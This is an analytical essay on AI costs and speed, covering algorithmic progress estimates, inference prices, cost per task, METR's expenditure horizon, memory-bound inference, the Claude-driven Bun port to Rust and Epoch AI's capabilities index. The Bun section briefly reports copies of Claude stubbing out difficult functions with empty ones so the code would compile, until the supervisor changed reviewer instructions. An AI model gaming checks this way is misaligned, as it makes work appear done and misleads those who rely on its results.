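N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters on the right are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra text, so the effective N and D grow exponentially. If they grow at rates g and h, then a year later a developer can reach the same error with e^(−g) times the parameters and e^(−h) times the text. Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so the computation needed for the same error falls by a factor of e^(g+h) a year,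 which they estimated at about 3.

A 2025 follow-up by Ho and colleagues, which Epoch AI lists among its estimates, put the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of capability at 6-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives much higher estimates. For each level, it tracks the least computation that any model had yet needed to reach it. The median fall across levels is 16-fold a year, and an average using weights that the author chose by judgement is about 60-fold.

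| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training, mostly pre-training | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Training to catch up with a known level, all phases, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (forecast for the next year) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a model, after removing the effect of chips and margins | 3 | 1.4 to 7.9 |

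*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the first and last of these rates with a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The halving times are close, at 8, 7½ and 6 months. But cheaper training doesn't always mean cheaper use. For example, a small model trained on extra text can cost more to train than a larger model of the same capability, but less to run.

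Catching up is also easier than going first. A developer who distils a model from a stronger one gets much of the benefit of the stronger model's training, yet the usual accounts count only the computation for the small model. Measuring progress by drawing lines between models also has problems. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's similarly capable Grok 4 and took around a fifth of the computation. If that fivefold monthly improvement continued for a year, it would compound to 5 to the power 12, or about 244 million times.

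Epoch AI's review offers a rough guess that training efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. It suggests that much of the improvement may come from better data and from a few older inventions that help more as models grow. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the computation. If gains like this make up most of the total, "algorithmic progress" partly reflects how much developers spend on larger models.

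### How open-weight models push prices down

Open-weight models trail the frontier by months. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2, then the best open-weight model, scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models that run on a single consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier.

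This lag limits how long a developer can charge extra for a new ability. Once an open model matches it, any company with suitable chips can sell it, and these companies compete on price. According to Gundlach and colleagues, by November 2025 open models offered most of the cheapest ways to reach low and middling scores on GPQA Diamond, while closed models held the top scores. In the middle range, the prices of closed models fell suddenly without a similar drop among open ones, which suggests that their sellers accepted lower profit margins. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* notes that cheap open models in May 2024 may also have forced down the prices of the closed models that followed. It also finds that open-model prices fall more slowly and more evenly across levels of quality.

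Closed-model developers rarely reduced the price of an existing model in the period these studies cover. They released a cheaper one instead.

### Thresholds, contamination and subsidies

Models with the same benchmark score can differ in capability. The rates of price decline that Epoch AI highlighted in 2025 included 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond. But each question has four possible answers, so guessing gets 25% on average, and Epoch AI puts the standard error of its scores at around 3 points. A cheap model can therefore reach 33% without being much like GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a related problem in older research on image recognition, where better algorithms seem to account for more of the improvement when the threshold is harder, because early models might have needed enormous amounts of computation to reach it at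 all.

A single benchmark score can obscure large differences in what two models can do. GPT-5.6 Luna came out eleven weeks after OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.5 and cost a fifth as much per token. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* counts 9 benchmarks in OpenAI's own results on which Luna beat GPT-5.5 and 14 on which it lost. Luna did better on most tests of professional and agentic work, but it scored 41% to GPT-5.5's 82% on a test of recall from very long documents. Whether a buyer got GPT-5.5's ability at an 80% discount therefore depends on the task.

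Contamination makes prices appear to fall faster than they do. If benchmark questions end up in a model's training data, or developers tune a small model for the test, the model reaches the threshold score without the ability that score is meant to measure. Epoch AI thinks such tuning became more common after 2024, and that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and are more brittle elsewhere. The 900-fold line ends with Phi 4, which raises this concern because it belongs to a Microsoft series known for training on text generated by other models. Nobody knows how much of the measured fall is due to contamination, since nobody has tracked the price of a fixed level of practical usefulness over the same years.

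The objection that subsidies keep prices low is weaker. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) claims that providers with spare capacity sell below the cost of serving the next customer, so prices could rise again. The company accounts that Epoch AI collected don't support this as a general rule. Anthropic took in $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on computing for inference. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, also took in more than they spent on computing for inference. All three companies lost money overall, mainly because of research. Company totals can also hide individual models that sell at a loss.

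Besides, subsidies can explain only a limited part of the decline. A provider that goes from charging twice its costs to charging half of them makes a one-time fourfold price cut. A 13-fold annual decline lowers the price by a factor of about 2,200 over three years.

### Cheaper copies and a stalled frontier

Falling prices are no evidence against the claim that AI's abilities have levelled off. If every developer stopped improving its best model tomorrow, today's best abilities would still get cheaper for years as competitors distilled them into smaller models, chips improved and profit margins shrank. Copying an existing ability costs less than developing a new one, and the gap is widening. Hindustan Times cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training frontier models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

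If AI stopped gaining new abilities, though, the price data would probably change. Prices fall fastest for new abilities, so the average decline would slow from 47% a quarter towards the 32% seen for two-year-old abilities, and perhaps lower. A three-year average is too coarse to show whether this slowdown has begun.

The claim that AI is getting cheaper at an ordinary rate has less support. Roodman and Bye write that AI's price falls four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries, apparently comparing logarithmic rates. Batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, so their price halved every five years, while AI's halves every 3.2 months. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older technologies, since the computing series stops in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973. But lower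 estimates of AI's price decline lead to a similar result. If the price falls fivefold a year, it halves every five months, twice as fast as that of DNA sequencing. Even the bottom of Gundlach and colleagues' interval for GPQA Diamond, 2.4-fold a year, is about the same as the rate for DNA sequencing.

Only the oldest and simplest abilities look ordinary by this measure. Their price has fallen 1.7-fold a year, halving every 16 months, which is about the pace for transistors. The price of newer abilities has fallen much faster, but only for about three years, and that pace would have to last ten years in total to put AI outside the historical range.

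## What a finished task costs

A company that pays a model to fix a software bug pays for every token the model reads and writes along the way, including the tokens in attempts that fail. The price of a token can therefore fall a long way while the price of a fixed bug hardly moves. What matters to the buyer is the cost per success:

cost per success = (tokens per attempt × price per token) / success rate

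The formula includes the success rate because a model that succeeds with probability s needs 1/s attempts on average. Suppose a model uses 1 million tokens per attempt at $10 per million and succeeds half the time. Each attempt costs $10, so each success costs $20. Its successor is priced at $1 per million tokens, but uses 8 million per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. Each attempt now costs $8, so each success costs $10. The cost per success has only halved, even though the token price has fallen tenfold.

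The formula assumes that failures are harmless and easy to spot, and that every attempt has the same chance of success. Real work often doesn't meet these assumptions. If checking each attempt takes $20 of someone's time, the cost per success in the example falls only from $60 to $35, and most of the $35 pays for checking. Retrying also doesn't help with tasks that a model always fails.

The success rate also depends on the buyer's standard. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from the organization's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

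### Why newer models use more tokens

On many tasks, reasoning models get more accurate the more tokens they write before they answer. An agent also has to read files, run programs and react to the results, and at each step it normally rereads everything that came before. If it takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, it handles 100,000 tokens of new material but rereads about 2.4 million tokens of old material. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored, roughly a tenth of the normal price according to Gundlach and colleagues. Even so, Gundlach and colleagues found that these stored tokens made up a significant part of the cost of SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software.

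In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years, while the models grew 4,000-fold. Without huge gains in efficiency, nobody could afford to run these models.

### The cost of setting a record

Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of running each model that set a new record on three benchmarks. Each year that cost rose 3- to 18-fold, while the cost of matching any fixed score fell about 5- to 10-fold. They show how both can happen with an example in which computation becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

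A year after a model sets a record, the same performance costs a fifth to a tenth as much, while the new record costs 3 to 18 times what the old one did when it was new. These rates imply that the best model is very roughly 15 to 180 times as expensive to run as one that matches last year's best.

However, the range is based on only seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions, and five each for the software and mathematics benchmarks. One unusually expensive model could change the trend a lot.

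Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much models improve when the budget stays fixed. Among the models with the best combinations of score and cost, the odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond rose 3.7-fold a year, or twofold a year with the cost of the test held constant. At those rates, a score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year, or to 66% at constant cost. About half the progress on this benchmark therefore came with higher spending.

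Money mattered much less in software and mathematics. Record scores improved only 12% faster than the cost-adjusted trend in software and 14% faster in mathematics. On the mathematics benchmark, a model that cost $0.10 to run did about as well as one that had cost $1 three months earlier.

These regressions can't prove that the spending caused the gains. Adjusting for cost doesn't change the trend among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, probably because seven models are too few to separate the effect of spending from the effect of time.

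### An index for the whole market

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tried to build a price index for AI like those that statistical agencies publish for computers. The usual method for software tracks each product's price while it is on sale, so it misses most progress in AI, which comes from new models.

Zhu therefore needed a measure of quality. The data cover 782 models and 64 benchmarks, and the capability score θ of model m comes from the equation

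logit(s) = a · (θ − d) + error

where s is the model's score on a benchmark, logit(s) is the logarithm of s/(1 − s), d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Ten benchmarks with enough results from both before and after mid-2024 link the older models to the newer ones. Zhu then joined the capability scores to list prices from February 2024 to August 2026 and fitted a second equation:

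log(price) = α + β · θ + δ + error

The term δ has a separate value for each month, so changes in δ show how prices move for models of equal capability. Zhu estimated δ over a window of several months, moved the window forward one month at a time and chained the results.

According to Zhu's revised paper, the price per token at constant capability fell by 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The method agencies use for software gives a fall of 7% a year. Even 40% is far slower than the falls of 5-fold or more in studies of the cheapest way to reach a given score. This is partly because Zhu averages over both expensive and cheap models.

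Zhu estimated the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it uses on a standard set of tests. This is actually a price per attempt, because Zhu doesn't divide it by the success rate. In the first version of the paper, Zhu reported that this price had stopped falling. With a seven-month window, it rose about 60% a year while the price per token fell 40%, but the 95% interval for the task price ran from a 36% fall to a fourfold rise. With a 13-month window, task prices instead fell faster than token prices, though that window yielded only five monthly changes, fewer than the twelve Zhu's rule required.

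Zhu therefore treated only the gap between the two rates as established. Both series contain the same token prices, so subtracting one from the other cancels some of their errors. The price per task rose 2.7-fold a year relative to the price per token, with an interval from 1.02 to 7, which barely excludes no change.

The revision withdraws even this result. It gives three estimates of the yearly change in the price per task, which disagree about its direction:

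| Method | Period | Yearly factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months together | April 2025 to July 2026 | 1.4 | 0.5 to 4.3 |
| Seven-month window | September 2025 to July 2026 | 2.2 | 0.9 to 5.8 |
| 13-month window | March to July 2026 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.9 |

The main problem is that Zhu's source measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied them to all earlier months. If a developer made a model more concise during its life, the index would miss it. So Zhu's data don't show whether the price of finished work is still falling. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that define the lowest costs in Roodman's study with Emberson, so they can't be used to test its estimate of a 13-fold yearly fall.

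### Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply

Ord calculates an AI agent's cost per hour of human work replaced by dividing the cost of attempting a task by the hours a person would need to do it. He uses tasks of the length that the model completes half the time in METR's tests, known as its 50% time horizon. If agents can do tasks three times as long each year and an attempt costs three times as much, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the length, the best agents become less competitive with people even as they complete longer tasks. Ord compares such record results to Formula 1, which shows what is possible rather than what is practical.

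His data come from a METR chart of how several models' performance changes with spending. Each model has a "sweet spot" where its hourly cost is lowest, and after that, extra spending buys less and less. At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more near their limits. GPT-5's hourly cost rises from about $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's reaches $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

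These are costs per attempt at a 50% success rate, so each success costs twice as much. A two-hour task costs about $240 per attempt with GPT-5, or $480 per success, while the engineer charges $240.

Ord found that models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, and called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. That seems a little strong for a handful of models on one chart, and he didn't plot the costs against release dates. He also suspected that METR's provisional prices were several times too high for OpenAI's reasoning models, which are the ones that make agents look as expensive as people.

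Ord also has a broader explanation for why costs would rise. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises his view that most recent gains in reasoning come from much more inference, the computation used each time a model runs, rather than from more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. In an OpenAI chart for its o1 model, 100 times more inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord infers that training would need a 10,000-fold increase to match the first gain. This matters for costs because a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all users, but someone has to pay for inference on every task.

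Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, and that harder tasks often need more steps. But it doubts that the added cost will last. Ord's comparison includes only models that were among the best when they came out, so it doesn't show how much cheaper the same abilities later became. For example, if reproducing a complex piece of software costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI's chart had no numbers on its computation axis and a newer training method has produced gains more than twice as steep as those from a common older one.

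Ord and Epoch AI are mostly describing different moments in the life of an ability, and a simple calculation shows how their claims fit together. Let the hourly cost of the newest agents grow by a factor g each year, and let the cost of any fixed ability fall by a factor f. The abilities that people can afford at a constant hourly cost then advance at this fraction of the headline rate:

1 / (1 + ln g / ln f)

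If g is 3 and f is 5, the fraction is about 0.6. The delay before a new ability becomes affordable then grows by about eight months every year, as Ord fears, but affordable abilities still improve exponentially. If the best agents' time horizon doubled every four months, the horizon at a constant hourly cost would double about every seven. Even if Ord is right about rising costs, that slower trend would still be very fast.

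### When an agent costs more than a person

METR (2026) has since proposed comparing agents with people directly, using what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants and had Anthropic's Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record. The interviews and the model's estimates both suggested that a further 1% improvement takes very roughly 16 hours of human work, which METR priced at $2,500.

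METR then let six models work alone for up to five days and $10,000 each. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 achieved the largest improvement, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described much of the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

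Even if $1,000 buys more from an agent than from a person, hiring the agent ten times may not be the best use of $10,000. METR's explanation is that agents find only certain kinds of improvement and make little further progress once they have found those, whereas people keep making progress at a fairly steady cost.

The results depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
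|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The cost of the human work is probably higher than METR's estimate, which leaves out contestants' background thinking and the published research they drew on. The agents spent 70 to 90% of their money on experiments, many of them wasteful, though METR doubts that cheaper experiments would change the horizons much. The agents were also handicapped by a starting point that already contained improvements made by AI, so some of the easy gains were gone.

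METR tested only agents working alone, while most researchers use AI as an assistant. The results were also out of date almost immediately, because the comparison leaves out Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*).

### ARC-AGI and the cost of the frontier

The ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles that are fairly easy for people but were long very hard for AI models. Gundlach and colleagues report that in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 attempted the original version at a cost of about $3,000 per task in its most expensive setting. Even if o3 had solved every puzzle, each solution would have cost about as much as 25 hours of an engineer's time at Ord's rate of $120 an hour. If the cost of that performance then fell 5- to 10-fold a year, as it did on the benchmarks Gundlach and colleagues studied,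 it would be $30 to $120 per task two years later.

A model that costs far more to run can still make each success cheaper, especially when earlier models almost always failed. The newer ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it in July 2026, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. If those scores were simply the share of tasks solved, Opus 5 could cost about 20 times as much per attempt as Opus 4.8 before its cost per success was higher.

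The evidence up to late 2025 suggests that advancing the frontier was getting more expensive. The cost of record-setting runs rose several-fold each year on all three of Gundlach and colleagues' benchmarks, and Ord's weaker data suggest the same trend. It is much less clear whether this continued in 2026. Zhu's index can't be used to tell, and Anthropic claims that Opus 5 doubles Opus 4.8's performance on Frontier-Bench at a lower cost per task. This is a developer's claim about a single test, but it suggests that a newer model doesn't have to cost more per task.

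If costs are still rising, benchmark records overstate how quickly AI becomes useful to ordinary buyers. This would fit the view that AI's effects spread slowly, since new abilities would start as luxuries and reach most firms later. It would also limit the trend, because a cost that rises tenfold a year turns a $10 task into a $10,000 task in three years, and buyers will stop paying unless the result is worth that much. Supply matters too. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so if the computation per task grows faster than that, the chips can serve fewer tasks. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power to raise the price of frontier access while everyday users move to smaller models.

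If AI gained new abilities while the cost per task stayed the same, it would be harder to argue that AI now improves mainly by getting cheaper and faster. There would also be one less reason to expect a slowdown, because developers wouldn't need ever larger budgets per task to keep setting records.

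## How much faster models run

The speed of a model can mean three different things. The time to the first token is how long a user waits before the model starts to answer. Tokens per second is how quickly the text then appears. The time to a finished result is how long the whole answer or job takes. For a single answer, the three are related by

time to result = time to first token + (tokens written / tokens per second)

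A model that generates tokens faster can still take longer to answer if it uses more of them. Ignoring the initial wait, a model that answers in 500 tokens at 50 tokens per second takes 10 seconds. A reasoning model might generate tokens four times as fast, at 200 per second, but use 10,000 of them and take 50 seconds. If 9,500 of those tokens are reasoning that the chatbot hides, the user sees nothing for the first 47 seconds.

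An agent repeats this cycle 20 to 100 times per task, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. Suppose a task takes 50 turns, each with a one-second wait, four seconds to write 400 tokens at 100 per second, and a five-second test of the agent's work. The task takes 500 seconds. Doubling the token speed cuts that to 400 seconds, and a model that wrote instantly would still need 300.

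### Why memory limits speed

A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so its speed at arithmetic determines how quickly the model reads. Writing is different, as IntuitionLabs' *GPU Inference Performance* (2026) explains, and depends mainly on memory. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the model normally writes them one at a time, and each time the chip has to fetch the active parameters and its stored record of the conversation. This sets a ceiling for a single user:

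tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can fetch per second. *Memory-Bound Inference*, by calwoo, uses the example of a small model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 14 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip fetches 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the whole model for each token takes at least 4.2 milliseconds, which limits output to about 238 tokens per second. On the newer B200, which SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists at 8 terabytes per second, the same model could write up to about 570 tokens per second.

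Providers can split a large model across many chips to combine their bandwidth, but reading the parameters from memory still limits speed. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* calculates that a 1.6-terabyte model on 20 H100s would take 27 milliseconds per token to fetch its parameters, or 37 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

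Providers use that idle time to serve many users together, which lowers the cost, but each user may then have to wait longer for the next token. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, measured this trade-off in mid-2026 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* reports how many tokens per second each chip produced in total when every user got 75 per second, and the same tests at 100 per second show the cost of faster service:

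| Chip | Total output at 75 per user | Total output at 100 per user | Increase in chip time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 247 | 193 | 1.3-fold |
| AMD MI355X | 91 | 57 | 1.6-fold |
| Nvidia B200 | 255 | 117 | 2.2-fold |

On the B200, serving a model a third faster therefore takes more than twice as much chip time per token. These figures measure the provider's extra cost. The premium it charges for a fast mode also depends on how much customers will pay to avoid waiting.

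### Ways around the limit

One remedy is to read fewer parameters, so the mixture-of-experts models that made AI cheaper also make it faster. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* describes recent open models with as many as 384 sub-networks and no increase in the number of parameters active at once.

Lower precision also raises the maximum speed. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 would quadruple it, but the model becomes less accurate, which limits how far developers can reduce precision.

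Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one reading of the parameters. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. It keeps the draft up to the first mistake and supplies the correct token there. If each drafted token has an independent chance a of being right and the small model drafts k of them, the average number of tokens per check is

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

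With four drafted tokens and an 80% chance for each, this comes to about 3.4. The real gain is smaller because drafting takes time and the large model does arithmetic on tokens it then rejects. That arithmetic adds almost no time when one user has the chip, but much more when the chip is busy serving many. mtrajan also warns in *Inference Blindness* that these remedies can interfere with one another, so their gains don't simply multiply.

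Specialised chips hold the parameters in memory on the chip itself. The chipmaker Cerebras builds its WSE-3 from an entire silicon wafer, and youngju (2026) gives the chip's bandwidth as 21,000 terabytes per second, some 2,600 times that of a B200. But the WSE-3 has only 44 gigabytes of this memory, so a 1.6-terabyte model would need 37 wafers. A chip from Groq, a competitor of Cerebras, has about 230 megabytes. According to Caballo Compute's *InferBench*, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 300 times that much even at 8 bits per parameter, so Groq has to spread it over hundreds of chips.

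### Measured trends

There seems to be no good public data series for the speed of a fixed capability, as there are for its price. Such a series would have to record how long successive models take to reach the same score under the same load, counting every reasoning token. The price studies can't replace it. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* notes that providers trade speed against price and deliberately uses the cheapest ones, so some of the measured fall in price could come from slower service.

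Hardware progress is better documented, and memory bandwidth, which matters most for a single user, has grown modestly. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which covers chips up to 2023, found that memory bandwidth doubled about every 4.1 years and computing performance every 2.3. Those are yearly gains of 18% and 35%, well below the 55% a year that Nordhaus found for computers after 1940. Bandwidth has risen faster since then. The B200 has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the H100, a gain that would have taken about five years at the earlier rate.

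Most of the much larger numbers in circulation measure capacity, which is how many requests a chip can serve at once. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares that with a 2.6-fold rise in peak computing performance at 8-bit precision. The remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from newer chips being better suited to agents, which reread long records and so depend heavily on memory and links between chips.

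In Li's model, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the study. In a check with one real AI model, however, the GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output. Li expects growth to slow, partly because Nvidia's next platform should increase capacity per chip by a factor of only 2.2.

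Measurements of a new chip may be out of date within a few months because software can improve its performance quickly. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that better software improved performance on jobs needing fast responses by up to five times in four months, on the same hardware.

A fairer comparison counts how many agents a system can run while giving each a set speed. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis now does this with AgentPerf, which replays recorded coding sessions and sets targets for tokens per second and time to the first token. Nvidia reports that a GB300 system supports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200. This figure is a vendor's best case, and it measures energy efficiency. It shows that the same service now takes much less electricity to supply, but it is little guide to how much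 sooner a user gets an answer.

Epoch AI assumes in its calculations that users expect at least 35 tokens per second, and SemiAnalysis's tests show that a very large open model can run at 100. But Epoch AI also reported in 2025 that models' responses to benchmark questions were getting longer. If Ord's estimate of a 100,000-fold increase in tokens per task over seven years is right, the number grew about fivefold each year, far more than gains in memory bandwidth could offset. The hardest tasks that models attempt therefore take longer than they used to.

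The time needed for a given task can still fall sharply. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, the later OpenAI model reached the same score with so many fewer tokens that it would finish in less than an eighth of the time at the same token speed. This compares only two models on one benchmark, but it suggests that shorter reasoning can cut the time to a result more than a new generation of chips can.

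### The Bun port

Running many copies of a model at once can also shorten a job. Jarred Sumner spent a year writing the first version of Bun, a popular toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs, by himself. He wrote it in the programming language Zig, and by 2026 it had grown to 535,496 lines. It had memory errors of a kind that another language, Rust, can often detect before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had Anthropic's Claude translate all the code into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Fable 5 model.

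He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns. The discussion became a written guide, and he then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote a piece of code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. Together they wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute.

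According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the Rust code took about two days and produced a program that didn't work at all. Fixing the roughly 16,000 errors that stopped it from compiling took about 12 more hours. Claude spent most of the remaining time getting Bun's existing tests to pass on six combinations of operating system and processor.

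Sumner supervised for most of the 11 days. Minutes into the main run, copies of Claude were disrupting one another's unsaved work, so he banned the commands that caused it. When Claude later replaced difficult functions with empty ones to make the code compile, he changed the reviewers' instructions to stop it. He read much of the code himself and confirmed that the tests were really running.

The port used 690 million output tokens and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. A single copy writing 100 tokens per second would have needed 80 days to produce that much text, even without pausing to read or test anything. The port took 11 days because up to 64 copies worked in parallel. If all 64 had run throughout, each would have averaged only 11 tokens per second. The true average for a working copy was higher because fewer than 64 ran at times, but the copies clearly spent much of their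 time on things other than writing.

Sumner estimates that the same job would have taken about a year for three engineers who knew the code, and that they could not have fixed bugs or added features during that time. "We never would've done that," he writes. His estimate is unverified, and he has an interest in the result. But the port itself is real. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which indicates that the new Bun runs on customers' machines.

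This is the best argument that speed matters for more than convenience. A team might rule out a project that would block all other work for a year, but the same project is worth trying if it takes 11 days. Ordinary technologies have had this effect too. A weather forecast is useless if it is finished after the weather arrives, and faster computers made forecasting a daily service. Most techniques for speeding up models are also routine engineering, and none of them adds to a model's knowledge.

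The Bun port depended at least as much on what each copy of the model could do as on how many copies ran. Sumner didn't at first expect the attempt to work, and 64 copies of a model that couldn't translate the code would only have produced errors faster. The port is therefore better evidence of growing ability than of a trend in speed, and counting it as evidence of both would be a mistake.

### What more speed cannot shorten

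Bun was unusually well suited to this approach. The old code specified exactly what the new code should do, different copies could translate different files, and more than a million automatic checks could detect mistakes. Many projects have none of these advantages. If each step depends on the result of the last, running extra copies doesn't speed up the work.

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for such cases. If a fraction p of a job becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

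1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

A 100-day project might consist of 80 days of writing and 20 days of experiments and review. If AI does the writing 100 times faster, the project takes 20.8 days, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even if the writing took no time, the project would be only five times faster. AI research is limited in the same way when experiments take a fixed time to run.

In Bun's case, if the model had generated its output instantly in the first stage, it would have saved two of the 11 days. Some tests took over a minute each, one slow search command could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine ran out of storage and crashed several times. Generating tokens faster would not have helped with these problems, though better hardware might have.

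Review is harder to speed up. The port added just over a million lines, and a person checking 500 lines an hour would need about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. Sumner avoided that delay by relying on tests and having copies of Claude review most of the code. The tests and reviews missed at least 19 faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one internal check also added a file to a list, but Rust leaves checks of that type out of finished programs, so the file was never added.

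The 11 days also exclude the work after the port, which took several times as long. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May but wasn't yet confident enough to release it. Claude Code adopted it 34 days later, on 17 June, and on 8 July the new Bun was still available to the public only as a test version. In the meantime it went through 11 rounds of security review.

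## Benchmark scores: flat, steady or accelerating

Benchmarks are the most direct public evidence on whether AI's abilities have levelled off, but any single benchmark covers only a few years of progress. Tests that separated the models of 2023 are far too easy for those of 2026, and the 2023 models would all have scored near zero on a test hard enough for the 2026 ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine such tests into one scale. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*).

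### Many tests on one scale

Epoch AI compares the method to chess ratings, which can rank two players who have never met because they have opponents in common. Like Zhu's price index, the ECI gives each model an ability, here C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a for how sharply it separates models. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

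Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. The ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ability of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML, while one with an ability of 140 should score 25% and 39%. ARC-AGI therefore separates the two models by 47 percentage points and WeirdML by 20.

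In practice, Epoch AI works the other way, from scores to abilities. Suppose a new model scores 72% on ARC-AGI, which puts its ability at about 150. If it scores 20% on a new test with a slope of 0.1, that test's difficulty must be about 164. Epoch AI can then use the new test to rate later models that nobody runs on ARC-AGI. It has to estimate all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training costs, so a model doesn't rate higher just for being newer.

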